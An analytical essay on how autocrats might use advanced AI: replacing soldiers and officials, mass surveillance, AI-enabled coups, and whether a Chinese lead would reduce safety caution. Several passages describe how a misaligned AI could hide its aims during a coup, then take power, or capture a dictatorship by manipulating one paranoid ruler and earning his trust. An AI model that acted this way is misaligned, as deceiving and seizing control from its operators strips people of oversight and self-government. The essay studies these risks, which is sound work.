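The soldiers, officials and workers a ruler depends on can refuse to obey him, and their reluctance to follow illegal or cruel orders has restrained many rulers. If AI systems loyal only to him did their work, strikes and civil disobedience would put much less pressure on him, and he could eventually discard even the supporters who had helped him.

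Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly worry about leaders who seize power this way, including in democracies. The same reasoning applies to an autocrat who wants to keep power. If machines could replace the officers and soldiers he distrusts, his fear of a coup would give him a reason to want very capable AI, because a poor system couldn't do the work of an infantry division.

AI could also help a ruler watch the rest of the population. In his interview with Spotmedia, Harari said that Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but still couldn't follow everyone all the time. A future dictator could collect data through cameras, phones and drones and use AI to analyze it. Harari said that Iran's government already uses facial recognition to catch women who drive without a headscarf.

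Some evidence suggests that rulers think this way. Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and researchers who studied the Chinese army's purchases think its leaders want AI partly because they don't trust their officers. Both are still far from replacing soldiers with robots. Forethought says its scenarios need AI far more advanced than what existed when it published its report in April 2025.

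Replacing soldiers with AI could be dangerous for the ruler, because creating a rival force can anger the regular army. Officers who saw the first robot brigades arrive would have a strong reason to attempt a coup while they still had soldiers to command. A careful ruler might therefore begin by using AI for surveillance and office work, which would threaten fewer armed men.

A ruler who replaced his officers with AI systems would depend instead on the engineers who train the systems and on the companies, possibly foreign, that supply the chips. He might also misjudge the AI. Forethought thinks people are less likely to use an obviously misaligned system in a coup, but might unknowingly use one that hides its aims. The coup could then succeed until the AI took power for itself. If the ruler had replaced his officers with such a system, he would have removed the only people able to stop it.

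Even so, substitution is probably the strongest reason to doubt that autocrats will treat AI as they have treated their armies. A ruler with advanced AI would compare it with his generals, and he already knows that they might stage a coup.

### Will dictators insist on control?

Some people expect autocrats to be unusually careful with AI because they care so much about power. Harari told Spotmedia that the last thing a dictator wants is to create something stronger than himself that he doesn't know how to control. Others go further and suggest that the Chinese Communist Party might be the first to invest seriously in making advanced AI obey, because the Party has so much to lose if the AI doesn't.

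Much of the military record supports the general idea, and so does China's insistence on controlling what its chatbots say during a technological race.

But a ruler who insists on control doesn't necessarily give up capability, because he could spend heavily on control research so that he can use the most powerful system available. He also has to notice the danger, and bad news often failed to reach Diem and Saddam. An official who has promised the ruler a loyal AI has little reason to report that it is misbehaving. The forecast is most convincing for a ruler who has already seen an AI disobey, and so far the best-documented cases have happened in American companies.

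### One paranoid individual

Harari expects autocrats to want control, but he doubts they will keep it. He points out that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets. An autocrat who gives AI too much power might become its puppet instead. He says that to take over a dictatorship, an AI "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual".

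He also explains why a dictator might take the risk. The Soviet Union collected information centrally, but its officials couldn't analyse it all. AI could analyse that much information, and might make a centralised state work better than a decentralised one. Centralised states would then gain the most from AI, but they would also be the easiest for AI to capture.

History mostly supports the argument, although subordinates are not the only danger to a ruler. Saddam fell to a foreign invasion and Bashar al-Asad to rebels. Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu lost power in 1989 when a popular uprising spread and the army stopped defending him. The argument also fits personalist regimes much better than autocracies in general. In Hanoi, for example, a group of men shared control, so an AI that fooled one of them would still have had to deal with the others.

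A ruler's paranoia might not help an AI. An adviser could easily turn a suspicious ruler against his generals with false reports of plots, and do enormous damage, but the ruler is also likely to suspect the adviser. To succeed, an AI would have to control all the separate agencies that report to a ruler like Saddam, or become so useful that he stopped consulting them.

Harari has said that the only thing missing for this kind of takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. If so, rulers' own distrust protects them for now, but years of good advice from an AI may be enough to erode it. Unlike a general, whose victories make him seem more dangerous to his ruler, an AI that is always right may come to seem reliable.

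Forethought is less confident than Harari that democratic institutions would stop a takeover, and thinks AI-enabled coups could occur even in established democracies. In its scenarios, the plotters bypass those institutions by controlling the systems that everyone else relies on. On either view, a dictator has good reason, whether or not he realizes it, to limit what any single AI controls.

### Would a Chinese lead mean less caution?

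Some Western writers on AI safety expect that if China led in AI, the leading developers would do less to prevent an AI takeover. One reason is that most of the early work on the danger came from the West, and these writers believe fewer people in China understand it deeply. They also expect any Chinese lead to be narrow, so that both countries would be racing at the crucial moment, whereas the United States might get far enough ahead to slow down. However, the Chinese government might stop its developers from racing each other by bringing them under one authority.

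Anthropic makes a related case for an American lead. It thinks the United States and its allies might gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped Chinese developers from evading export controls and copying American models. It says this lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies, and Chinese experts wouldn't necessarily be more willing to cooperate with a country that was holding them back.

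The simple claim that China has few people working on safety is getting harder to defend. Sun and colleagues work mainly at Zhejiang University, Ant and Alibaba, and a national science programme helped pay for their research. They used 1,024 Chinese-made Ascend processors, a serious commitment of scarce equipment, to train the largest version of R1 to be safer. Most of Xie's team works at Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese transport company Didi. But both studies are about refusing harmful requests, so they are weak evidence that Chinese developers are preparing for a system that resists its operators.

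China's official safety framework discusses that danger but is only guidance. Chinese developers had announced no pause like the American ones by the start of December 2026. The little that outsiders can see therefore fits the expectation of less caution.

The argument about a narrow lead has little to do with autocracy, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an American company that was barely ahead would face the same pressure.

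The number of safety researchers in China is a poor guide to what Xi would do if he became frightened of AI, because he can move money and people quickly. But he would still need advisers willing to tell him that the country's best AI system was dangerous, and since 2023 he has removed many of the men who might have given him similar warnings about his army.
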